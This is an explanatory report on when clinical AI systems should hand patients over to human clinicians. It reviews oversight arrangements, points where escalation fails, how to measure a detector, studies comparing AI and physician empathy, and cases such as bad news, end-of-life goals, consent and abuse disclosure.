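# When clinical AI should hand over to a human: compassion, emotion and clinical intuition

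## What escalation means in clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of health care. Some systems read records or scans and suggest a diagnosis to a doctor. Others deal with patients directly by taking down their symptoms before an appointment, drafting answers to their messages or talking with them about their mood. Escalation means handing a decision or conversation from such a system to a human because the system should not continue alone. Clinicians have long done this among themselves. A nurse calls a doctor, or a junior doctor wakes a senior one, often with little more reason than a feeling that something is wrong. With software, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a reason to escalate, and it is hard to write a rule for a patient's fear or a doctor's unease.

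### The systems

Decision support tools may screen patients, suggest a diagnosis or estimate the course of an illness, and a clinician reads the result before anything happens to the patient. Under the clinical guide *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, that clinician stays accountable for the decision. The guide still lists explicit escalation pathways for suicidal thoughts, risk of violence and psychosis among its safeguards, because large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) can misread what a user means and fail to recognise a crisis.

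An intake assistant collects the patient's history before a visit, and a triage assistant sorts patients by urgency. Patient-message tools draft or send replies to the messages patients send their clinic between visits, where a request for a repeat prescription can include a line about despair. Purpose-built mental health chatbots, such as Therabot, offer something closer to therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind Therabot, notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that humans monitored its trial.

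People also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for health, whether or not a clinic is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to their conversations. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT can now connect to your Apple Health data*.

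### How many people use them

About a third of US adults use AI chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34% did so for at least one of eight reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing their symptoms, 18% to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is effectively triage. A separate poll from February and March, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had used chatbots for health over the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health.

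Figures for emotional support vary much more, mostly because the questions and the groups surveyed differ. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults uses chatbots for it, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at one in five among those under 30. The figure was higher in a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 that asked about "mental health support", in which 34% had used a chatbot for it at some time and 27% in the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) also gives nearly a third, but only among adults who already use generative AI. In Britain, about one in four students surveyed at one university, Bath, had used generative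 AI this way in the preceding six months, according to RTTNews' *Study Reveals Growing Use Of AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (2026).

Across these surveys, people who are doing badly use chatbots more. Gawel reports that almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to these tools for help. At Bath, use was particularly common among students with very low well-being. Young Americans who had used a chatbot for mental health in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. These findings don't show whether the chatbots help or harm, but they do mean that the people most likely to need a human are over-represented among the users.

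KFF found that 58% of people who had asked an AI about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 42% of those who had asked about physical health. Many of these people presumably had no need to. For those who did, the conversation with the chatbot may have been the only chance for anyone to notice the problem.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. It then claimed 800 million weekly users, so that share comes to 1.2 million people a week, or about 7,000 an hour. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives the same weekly figure. A company with that many users can't have a doctor look at every conversation, as a clinic can, and this limits its choice of oversight regardless of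 principle.

### Where the human stands

Under the tightest form of oversight, a human approves every output before it takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a trial of something close to this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's conversational medical system AMIE. g-AMIE takes the patient's history but gives no individual advice. A primary care physician, who can review the case later, must authorise any diagnosis or treatment. In a randomised study with actors as patients, independent physicians rated g-AMIE above human clinicians working under the same restriction on history taking and on the diagnosis and plan. But the physician approves only the medical advice, after the chat has ended, so nobody is there to stop the system if it answers a distressed patient clumsily.

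A human can also watch the conversation live and interrupt. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, ran AMIE this way with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice, who chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician followed each chat over a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, ready to make a safety stop, an interruption under four criteria fixed in advance: immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, significant emotional distress "related to the AI interaction", potential for clinical harm, and the patient's request to end the session. Afterwards the physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors AMIE had made.

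No physician stopped a chat, but this is weaker evidence about emotional judgement than it sounds. Clinic staff had established that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. Zero stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The distress criterion, read literally, covers distress about the software, so a patient in despair about the illness itself would have to come under another criterion.

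In the loosest arrangement, no human is watching, and the system itself calls one. ChatGPT has had an optional version of this since May 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. A user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case, with a target of one hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice that gives the general reason but no transcript. The person who finally gets in touch with the user is therefore a friend or relative who knows almost nothing about the conversation.

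*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the system cannot work without a person's participation or authorisation. This differs from "human-on-the-loop", where a person monitors the system and may intervene. In the broad sense, "human-in-the-loop" refers to the whole field, so it covers both a physician who must approve and a physician who can interrupt.

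The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked several experts on mental health care whether clinical AI always needs a human involved, and they disagreed. Arthur Kleinman said a human must always be there. Jacobson said yes for now, because no generative AI is ready to treat people on its own. Hank Greely would put the burden of proof on the promoters of AI, but would not require a human if they could show that care is at least as good without one. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would decide task by task, with little supervision for booking a follow-up and a great deal for a definitive diagnosis. All of them want a human involved in the risky decisions today. The main disagreement, which divides Greely and Kleinman, is whether any amount of evidence could change that.

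### "I don't want to be a burden"

An invented case illustrates the remaining distinctions. A clinic's intake assistant questions patients by text before urgent appointments. A man of 71 with advanced cancer has booked an appointment because pain keeps him awake. The assistant asks who helps him at home. He writes that his daughter drives over every evening after work, and adds, "I don't want to be a burden."

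The sentence could mean any of four things. He may simply feel bad about the driving. He may be playing down his pain to avoid troubling anyone, in which case the history the assistant is collecting is wrong. He may want to stop treatment. Or he may wish he were dead, which clinicians call passive ideation, as distinct from active ideation (thoughts of killing oneself) and intent.

Sorting them out takes emotional judgement, a loose term for several abilities. Somebody has to notice that the man feels something, recognise what it is, and respond with compassion, or he may not say any more. If he does want to stop treatment, the decision depends on what matters to him, which his scans can't show. Another of these abilities is intuition, a judgement whose grounds the clinician cannot fully state. Barron describes psychiatric competence partly in these terms, as a sensitivity to tone of voice,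 body language and the felt sense of a patient's emotional state, which takes years to develop. He thinks machines could eventually acquire it, since he sees clinical trials as a way to turn this sort of intuition into reproducible knowledge. An assistant that works by text, however, receives neither tone of voice nor body language.

What the assistant does next can take several forms, which are easy to run together:

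- It gives him the number of a helpline or of the palliative care team. This is referral: it advises him to contact someone, and whether he does is up to him.
- He asks whether he should stop chemotherapy, and it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, the information or the authority. This is abstention. Nobody else need ever hear that he asked.
- The clinic has a rule that when the model is unsure how urgent a case is, a nurse decides how soon the patient comes in. This is deferral, a rule about who decides a given case.
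- A nurse gets the conversation itself and takes over from there. This is escalation, and the transfer is the handover. If the assistant connects him directly to a nurse who already knows about the case, it is a warm handover.

A system can do the first two perfectly and still leave the man alone with his sentence. Encouraging a user to ring a crisis line, as ChatGPT does, is referral, however urgent the wording.

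### Five points of failure

Suppose he does need a human that evening. The escalation can fail at five points.

1. The system misses the signal. It files the sentence under "support at home: daughter" and moves on to his medication.
2. The system misjudges its own limits. It registers that the remark matters, then treats it as something it can deal with, reassures him and concludes that his mood is fine. This is partly a failure of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.
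3. The threshold is wrong. The model scores the remark at 0.3 on a scale of concern, and the clinic has set the alert at 0.5. Had the clinic set it at 0.05, the nurse might have had so many alerts that she stopped reading them.
4. The system recognises the problem and doesn't act. Its summary for the doctor mentions "possible hopelessness", while the chat carries on with the pain scale and no alert goes out. Researchers can measure this as a recognition-action gap: the rate at which a model that has recognised a crisis omits a step that clinicians specified for it.
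5. Nobody suitable receives the case. The alert lands in a shared inbox on Friday evening, or reaches a clinician who accepts the software's "low risk" label against her own better judgement (automation bias).

These failures compound, so a good result at one point is little evidence that the whole chain works. If each of the five points works nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 59% of the patients who need a human get a suitable one (0.9⁵). The 59% is only an illustration, because the points are probably not independent. A vague remark, for example, is probably hard to handle at several of them.

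The form of oversight matters here too. A physician who watches the chat live can catch the man's remark even if the software misses it, and one who reads the transcript the next morning can still catch it later. But if oversight depends on the system calling a human, a remark it misses will go unnoticed because no one has a reason to look.

### Measuring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector picks out the conversations that need a human. Take 1,000 invented conversations, of which 100 need one:

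| | Needs a human | Does not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The detector misses the other 20. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (80 of 170, or 47%). Of the three, the nurse notices positive predictive value, because it measures how often an alert is worth her time. It falls as true cases become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

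None of the three measures is enough on its own to judge a detector. A detector can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every conversation, or 100% specificity by flagging none.

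## Decisions that call for compassion or turn on the patient's values

Someone has to decide which cases belong to a human before anyone can count the ones a system misses. That is easy for crushing chest pain, because the patient needs physical care and drugs that software can't provide. It is harder for a conversation, because software can always produce another reply, so the reason for stopping has to be something other than its inability to continue.

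People give four different reasons, often together. They are worth considering separately, because a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four reasons to keep a decision human

One reason to leave a decision to a human is that the human may judge better. For example, a doctor might notice that a man with cancer has gone quiet and work out why, while the software misses it. This is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it, and it weakens as models improve. A hospital that reserves a decision for humans for this reason alone should expect to let software make it one day, and should say in advance what test result would change its policy.

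The patient may also be entitled to have a person answer for the decision. When a treatment stops and the family wants to know why, someone has to explain, and someone has to face the consequences if the decision was careless. A model can generate both the explanation and the apology, but it can't face consequences such as losing a licence, however accurate it is. A human therefore has to make the decision, though software could still do most of the talking. A doctor who approves forty outputs an hour without reading them is only nominally answerable. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* takes a similar position, that a system can acknowledge distress without posing as a clinician with feelings, but a responsible professional must stay identifiable when advice needs clinical judgement.

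The right answer to some decisions depends on what the patient values, such as whether three more months of life are worth another round of chemotherapy. Many patients have no settled view when the question first comes up, and they form one by talking it through. A model that predicts choices more accurately doesn't help here, because there may not yet be a preference to predict. However, this is the weakest of the four arguments for involving a human, because software can also hold a conversation. It has to rely on the argument from answerability, which is that whoever frames the options can sway the patient's choice, so the patient should be able to find out who framed them.

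Lastly, care from a person may be part of the treatment. A dying woman may want her doctor to sit with her, and if what matters to her is that he gave up his afternoon, better text from an AI will not replace that. This reason for handing over to a human could also weaken, but only if what patients want changes.

The little evidence on what the public wants fits answerability best. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five deliberations held in 2024, in which 159 people in Michigan each spent five and a half hours hearing from experts and debating in small groups. Participants wanted to know when AI plays a part in their care, how it reaches decisions and who is responsible for it. Nearly half of them worked in health care, so they were not a cross-section of the public. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*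 (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025), human review was a main theme of workshops with 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 6 clinicians. Neither group sorted particular decisions by whether software may make them, so a clinic can't learn from these studies whether its patients would mind hearing bad news from a machine.

### Who writes the kinder reply

Compassion used to be the standard example of what machines would lack. In 2019 the Topol Review, a technology plan for the NHS commissioned by the UK government, listed it among the skills AI cannot replicate. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who had written them, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, against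 4.6% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026).

Most later studies had similar results. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 favoured AI and two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. They could pool 13 of the studies, and in these ChatGPT's empathy ratings were on average 0.87 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means a rater comparing one reply from each would have a 73% chance of finding the chatbot's more empathic.

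The average covers very different results. Clinicians answered their own patients with access to the records in only two of the 15 studies. Dermatologists beat the chatbot by 0.99 standard deviations in one, and the chatbot led by 0.48, about half the average, in the other. In the only study that used a validated questionnaire, ChatGPT beat neurologists by 0.15, or 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, though that study used just four patient emails and is also weak evidence. By contrast, the chatbot's lead was 1.91 in the forum study. Three studies are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that the gap is smaller when the clinician knows the patient or the researchers measure empathy more carefully.

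Richter and colleagues' newer review gives an even larger lead, 1.02 standard deviations, but it is weak confirmation. It pools four studies, its search ended in March 2025, and its evidence includes the same forum study. The reviewers found no randomised trials and no studies of long-term trust. Both reviews also deal mainly with models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may well write better.

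Even a perfect study of this kind would leave out most of what happens between a patient and a clinician. The raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were all onlookers who hadn't asked the question and didn't have to live with the answer. They read text, so they couldn't credit anyone for keeping quiet at the right moment. Some of them were probably rewarding length, since in one study ChatGPT's full replies were rated above those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies had no significant lead. A reply can also score well and still be a serious mistake. If the intake assistant warmly told the man who doesn't want to be a burden that his daughter surely doesn't see it that way, an onlooker might give the reply five out of five, even though it would close the subject before anyone found out whether he wants to die.

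The objection that the raters weren't the patients has only limited force outside medicine. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe earlier experiments in which people wrote about a difficult situation of their own, received a reply from a human or an AI, and still rated the AI's higher. The quality of the human competition matters, however. In one of their own studies, with replies by undergraduate research assistants, AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale for empathy. In the next, which used replies by trained crisis responders and others whom judges had picked for their empathy, the lead was 0.18. (The situations also differed, so the writers may not explain all of the drop.)

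### The same words under another name

Readers also care who they think wrote the reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 of the 2023 forum questions and gave each of 1,454 online participants one question with one reply. Half the design varied who had really written the reply and the other half varied what the participant heard about its author. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

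| | Reader told "chatbot" | Reader told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Scores differed by about one point depending on the real author and by about 0.3 depending on the stated author. So a chatbot labelled as a chatbot still scored higher than a doctor labelled as a doctor, and a chatbot labelled as a doctor scored highest.

Other experiments keep the text the same and change only the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labelled as written by a human or an AI. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them, but lost some of this benefit if they suspected that the human had used AI. *Influence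 of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested labels on medical advice with 2,280 participants. The advice seemed less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled "AI" or "human + AI", and the second label accurately describes an AI draft that a doctor has checked.

Labelling advice as AI-written seems mainly to weaken the reader's sense that someone feels with them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separates three kinds of empathy. AI-written advice scored higher than human advice on understanding the person (4.17 against 3.50) and on wanting to help (4.28 against 3.93). Scores for feeling with the person did not differ significantly by real author, but they were lower when the advice was labelled "AI" (3.08) than when it was labelled "human" (3.41). Rubin and colleagues likewise found that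 the AI label lowered ratings mostly for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. These results give some support to the idea that care from a person is part of the treatment, but ratings taken minutes after reading a message don't measure outcomes, and none of these experiments followed anyone through an illness.

The penalty also has limits. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, onlookers who knew which replies came from AI still rated them above those of crisis line workers, 3.91 to 3.41. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that a nurse's name made advice more credible, but that whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered more. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, users of a stress-management chatbot disagreed about its sympathetic tone. One called the mimicry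 of empathy "annoying", while another knew the message was automated and found it "kind" anyway.

When people can choose, they slightly prefer a human. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' first three studies chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, knowing they would get what they chose. In the first study, a quarter of the participants chose AI more often than not. The preference may be stronger when people want emotional contact. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

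Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred the AI's drafts by 0.30 points out of 5, but were less satisfied when told that AI had written them. A clinic that cared only about satisfaction scores would therefore use AI without disclosing it. That would be incompatible with answerability, because a patient who doesn't know how a decision was made can't hold anyone to account for it.

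### What reserving a decision can cost

The clinician who takes over from software often lacks the time or good will assumed so far. In Ruben and colleagues' study, coders rated how hurried each reply seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. Doctors scored 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11, the largest gap among the 13 features coded. Those doctors were volunteers on a forum, but a doctor who is an hour behind with her appointments is probably not much more patient. Some clinicians are also curt or contemptuous with people they find difficult. Handing these people over to a human for compassion may take them away from the only patient responses they have had.

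People often disclosed more to AI because they feared a human's judgement, according to research cited in *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025). Similarly, people in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues gave discomfort as one reason for asking a chatbot. If a patient is too ashamed to tell her doctor about drinking or incontinence, a rule that only a doctor may raise the subject could leave the problem undiscovered.

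Handing over to a human can also make patients wait. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* (Goto, Barberio and Saligan, 2026) cites estimates that the need for palliative care in the United States is 1.8 to 3.3 times what the specialist workforce can provide. If so, specialists can see at most 30% to 56% of the patients who need them. If only specialists were allowed to discuss the end of life, the rest would have to wait, and some would die before having that conversation. Even if participants in an experiment are happy to wait weeks for a kind message, we can infer little from that about somebody in pain.

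One way round this is for AI to help the human. In the randomised trial in *Human 2.0?*, people answering requests for emotional support received suggestions from an AI as they wrote. Their replies became more empathic than those of a control group, especially among people who had at first found it hard to give support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, but in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Patients may also think less of a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's empathy at 4.00 points when they heard nothing about AI and 3.80 when they heard that the doctor used it for administration. This small drop is worth accepting if the help frees up half an hour with the patient.

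These drawbacks are a good argument against keeping software out of sensitive conversations altogether, but a weaker one against reserving the final decision for a human, because even a rushed doctor can take responsibility for what she decides. A clinic that reserves a decision should name who will make it and by when. If it can't, the patient may be left without a decision from either the software or a human, and the clinic should let the software do more than it otherwise would.

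### Giving a grave diagnosis

Clinicians learn to break bad news in steps. They find out what the patient already suspects and how much she wants to know, tell her in plain words, and then respond to her reaction before discussing treatment. An AI could do much of the preparation, such as asking whether she wants someone with her, finding an early appointment and drafting a plain version of the report. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which pathology reports simplified by GPT-4 raised patients' comprehension scores from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 and cut consultation time by 70%. After the appointment, the AI could answer her questions at any hour.

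The AI should hand over to a human before the patient hears the news. What to say next depends on whether she cries, goes blank or starts asking about her job, and an assistant that works by text can detect little of this. The person who tells her should also be able to stay involved, since she will want to know what happens now and who will take care of it.

Muthukumar's experiment is about the closest thing to a test, though not a close one. Thirty people rated replies to nine scenarios, some of which required delivering difficult news. ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and health professionals averaged 2.6. But the professionals, recruited online, spent 8 to 15 minutes on the whole form, or less than two minutes per reply. Neither the chatbots nor the professionals had to respond to what the patient said next.

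In practice, software may break the news of a diagnosis before a clinician does, without anyone having decided that it should. US patients can often read a test result in their online record before their doctor has, and they can paste it into a chatbot. If a woman does this and asks whether "invasive carcinoma" means cancer, a refusal leaves her alone with the result. A better response is to tell her that it does, leave the prognosis to someone who knows her case, ask whether anyone is with her, and get a clinician to call the same day. A clinic's own assistant can arrange that call, but a general chatbot usually has to refer her to a clinician instead.

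### Choosing goals of care near the end of life

Goals of care are what treatment is supposed to achieve, such as a longer life, comfort, getting home or living until a wedding. Patients work these out largely through conversation, which an AI can start. It can ask the 71-year-old man what a good day looks like, what frightens him and what he would give up for more time. It can then explain what another round of chemotherapy involves and write down his answers in his own words. He may find it easier to say that he is tired of treatment when his daughter isn't in the room.

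The assistant should hand over to a human before anyone makes a recommendation or decision, because whoever recommends a plan needs to know which options the patient really has and be able to change the plan if he changes his mind. The handover should come sooner if he says something like "I don't want to be a burden". He may want to spare his daughter the driving, which is a poor reason to stop treatment if a community nurse could visit instead. An assistant that recorded "prioritises not burdening family" as one of his values, even accurately, would be treating a solvable problem as a preference.

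Because there are so few specialists, the human who takes over will often have to be a family doctor or a nurse, perhaps with a specialist joining by video. Goto and colleagues describe such a programme for children in rural areas, in which a palliative care provider who already knew the family joined the hospice nurse's home visits remotely.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Sometimes doctors must decide whether to keep a patient on a ventilator when he is unconscious and has left no instructions. The usual rule is that a relative, as surrogate, should choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives are not very good at this. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies that put hypothetical treatment choices to patients and surrogates separately, and the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly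 68% of the time.

Rid and Wendler proposed an alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various states of illness, and fit a model that relates their answers to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. For an unconscious patient, the model would give the probability that someone with his characteristics would want the ventilator. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, in which a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records would estimate what he would want.

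The main argument for such a predictor is that it might be right more often than surrogates. If a well-calibrated predictor gave an 80% probability that a patient would refuse the ventilator, following it would go against the wishes of one such patient in five. Surrogates of average accuracy are wrong about one time in three. The predictor would also help patients who have no relatives, and it could ease the burden on families, many of whom feel for years that they decided whether the patient lived.

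Critics reply that the group model treats the patient as a member of a category. Even if 80% of men his age would refuse the treatment, that isn't *his* reason for refusing, and respecting his autonomy is supposed to mean respecting his reasons. Defenders can answer that he might well care more about getting the treatment he wanted than about how others chose it. That seems true of some people, and a clinic could ask patients about it while they are well. The personalised model answers the objection better, but it requires searching private messages that he wrote for other purposes.

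A harder problem is telling whether a prediction is correct. Researchers can check a predictor against survey answers, but most respondents are not in the state the survey describes, and healthy people often rate life with a serious disability as worse than people living with one do. A predictor could therefore match the survey answers perfectly and still be wrong about a patient who can't correct it. Who pays for the predictor also matters, because a hospital saves money when its predictions tend towards stopping treatment.

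If a hospital uses a predictor at all, it is safest to show the prediction after the family has described the patient in their own words. Seeing "82%" first would probably shape what they remember. This order also leaves the decision with people who can explain it. The predictor should not be used when the patient can still speak, like the man with cancer, because someone can ask him.

### Judging capacity and taking consent

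Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians usually check whether the patient understands the relevant facts, appreciates that they apply to her, can reason about the options, and can express a choice. AI can already help patients understand the facts. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including five in which AI took part in obtaining consent. In randomised trials, patients helped by AI understood the risks of a procedure better than patients whose doctor explained them, and were less anxious before a knee replacement. For vasectomy, clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 with the AI and 6.7 without it, and consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.

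The explanations need checking, because in one of the studies ChatGPT invented 37% of its references. Its answers also tended to be too hard to read, although in another study asking it to simplify them lowered the reading level from about twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth.

A patient can pass a quiz on the risks and still lack the capacity to decide. A man with gangrene may accurately describe what happens to people who refuse an amputation, yet believe that his own foot is fine. The comprehension scores in these trials wouldn't reveal that belief. They also can't show whether he is choosing freely, which is especially doubtful by text, where his son may be typing the answers.

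An AI can give a patient an explanation, ask him to restate it in his own words, and pass on his mistakes and questions. It should hand over to a clinician when his answers don't fit together, when he seems confused, or when someone else seems to be answering for him. A refusal is not evidence of incapacity just because the software rates it as unwise. Only a clinician should conclude that a patient lacks capacity, even if a model someday does better on test cases, because the finding takes away his right to decide and he needs a person whose judgment he can challenge.

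### Responding to a disclosure of abuse

A woman filling in a questionnaire about headaches writes that her husband pushed her into a door. She may never have told anyone, and she may have told the software because it isn't a person. The software's next step can put her in danger, since her husband may have her phone or the password to her medical record.

The assistant can safely say that it's glad she mentioned it and that this isn't her fault, ask whether it's safe for her to talk now, and find out how someone can contact her without his knowing. It shouldn't press for details, and it should keep the disclosure out of any summary that he could open. Messaging a friend or relative, as in ChatGPT's trusted contact scheme, would be a terrible idea here, because the contact she nominated may be her husband.

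When a patient discloses abuse, a trained human should take over as soon as she agrees, preferably through a warm handover so she doesn't have to repeat her story. The software should never decide whether to report the abuse or to whom. The law often requires clinicians to report suspected child abuse, but the rules for adults vary, and a report can make a violent partner more dangerous. A human needs to weigh that risk with her and be there to help if reporting goes wrong.

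Even with better detection, a conflict remains. If she spoke freely because she thought no human would hear, escalation breaks that understanding, and she may not speak again if she learns of it only afterwards. The assistant should tell her at the start who can read her answers and what they may have to pass on. Some people will then say less. A clinic has to accept that, because otherwise it would be relying on a false impression to get disclosures from the patients whom another betrayal would harm most.

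## What clinical intuition is worth and how a system can use it

A clinic can decide in advance that a human will deliver bad news and judge capacity, but it can't predict which patients will give a nurse the feeling that something is wrong. These feelings only add false alarms unless they carry information. If they do, a system needs a way to act on them, and a clinic that replaces the nurse with software should know what it loses.

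### Where intuitions come from

In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. When the researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and new staff now learn the cues in a training programme.

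Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use these nurses as an example of intuition that works. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They ended up agreeing on most things, including Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a pattern stored in memory and the pattern supplies the answer. A nurse recognises a sick infant much as anyone can hear over the phone that a friend is tired.

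On this account, an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, even ones nobody can name, and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The neonatal nurses met both conditions, with a blood test soon showing whether they had been right. Stock pickers have hardly any valid cues to learn. In some environments, people even learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein's example is an early 20th-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He was spreading the infection himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

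A system should weight a clinician's worry by what she is judging and how often she has found out whether she was right, rather than by how strongly she feels it. People can be sure of their judgments even when those judgments are poor. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced he could tell who would do well. He stayed convinced after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

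### Evidence that a worry carries information

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed 3,890 consultations in Flanders, in which general practitioners and community paediatricians saw children with an acute illness. At the end of each one the doctor recorded a clinical impression (whether the history and examination pointed to serious illness) and a gut feeling (whether something seemed wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why). The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and these are the ones for whom a gut feeling might have changed something:

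| | Later admitted with a serious infection | Not admitted with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling, or unsure | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about a third of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others. The ratio of these shares, called the likelihood ratio, is 25.5. A gut feeling raised the chance of serious infection from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. If the doctors had acted on every gut feeling, they could have caught two of the six missed cases, with 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is a rough estimate because it rests on six cases (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82), but even the low end would make gut feeling a useful sign.

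The children who triggered a gut feeling were often drowsy, didn't laugh, breathed abnormally or had had convulsions. Parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones also made a gut feeling much more likely, while the child's temperature made no difference. Together, the features the researchers recorded explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so most of what the doctors were responding to remains unknown. Senior doctors had gut feelings less often than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that the cues become part of a doctor's ordinary assessment with experience.

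Other studies found less value in gut feeling. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that it was of limited value in feverish children in an emergency department, especially when it came from junior doctors, though a sense of reassurance did help to rule out serious bacterial infection. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors associated with gut feeling, they found no association between gut feeling and children returning to the surgery in a worse state.

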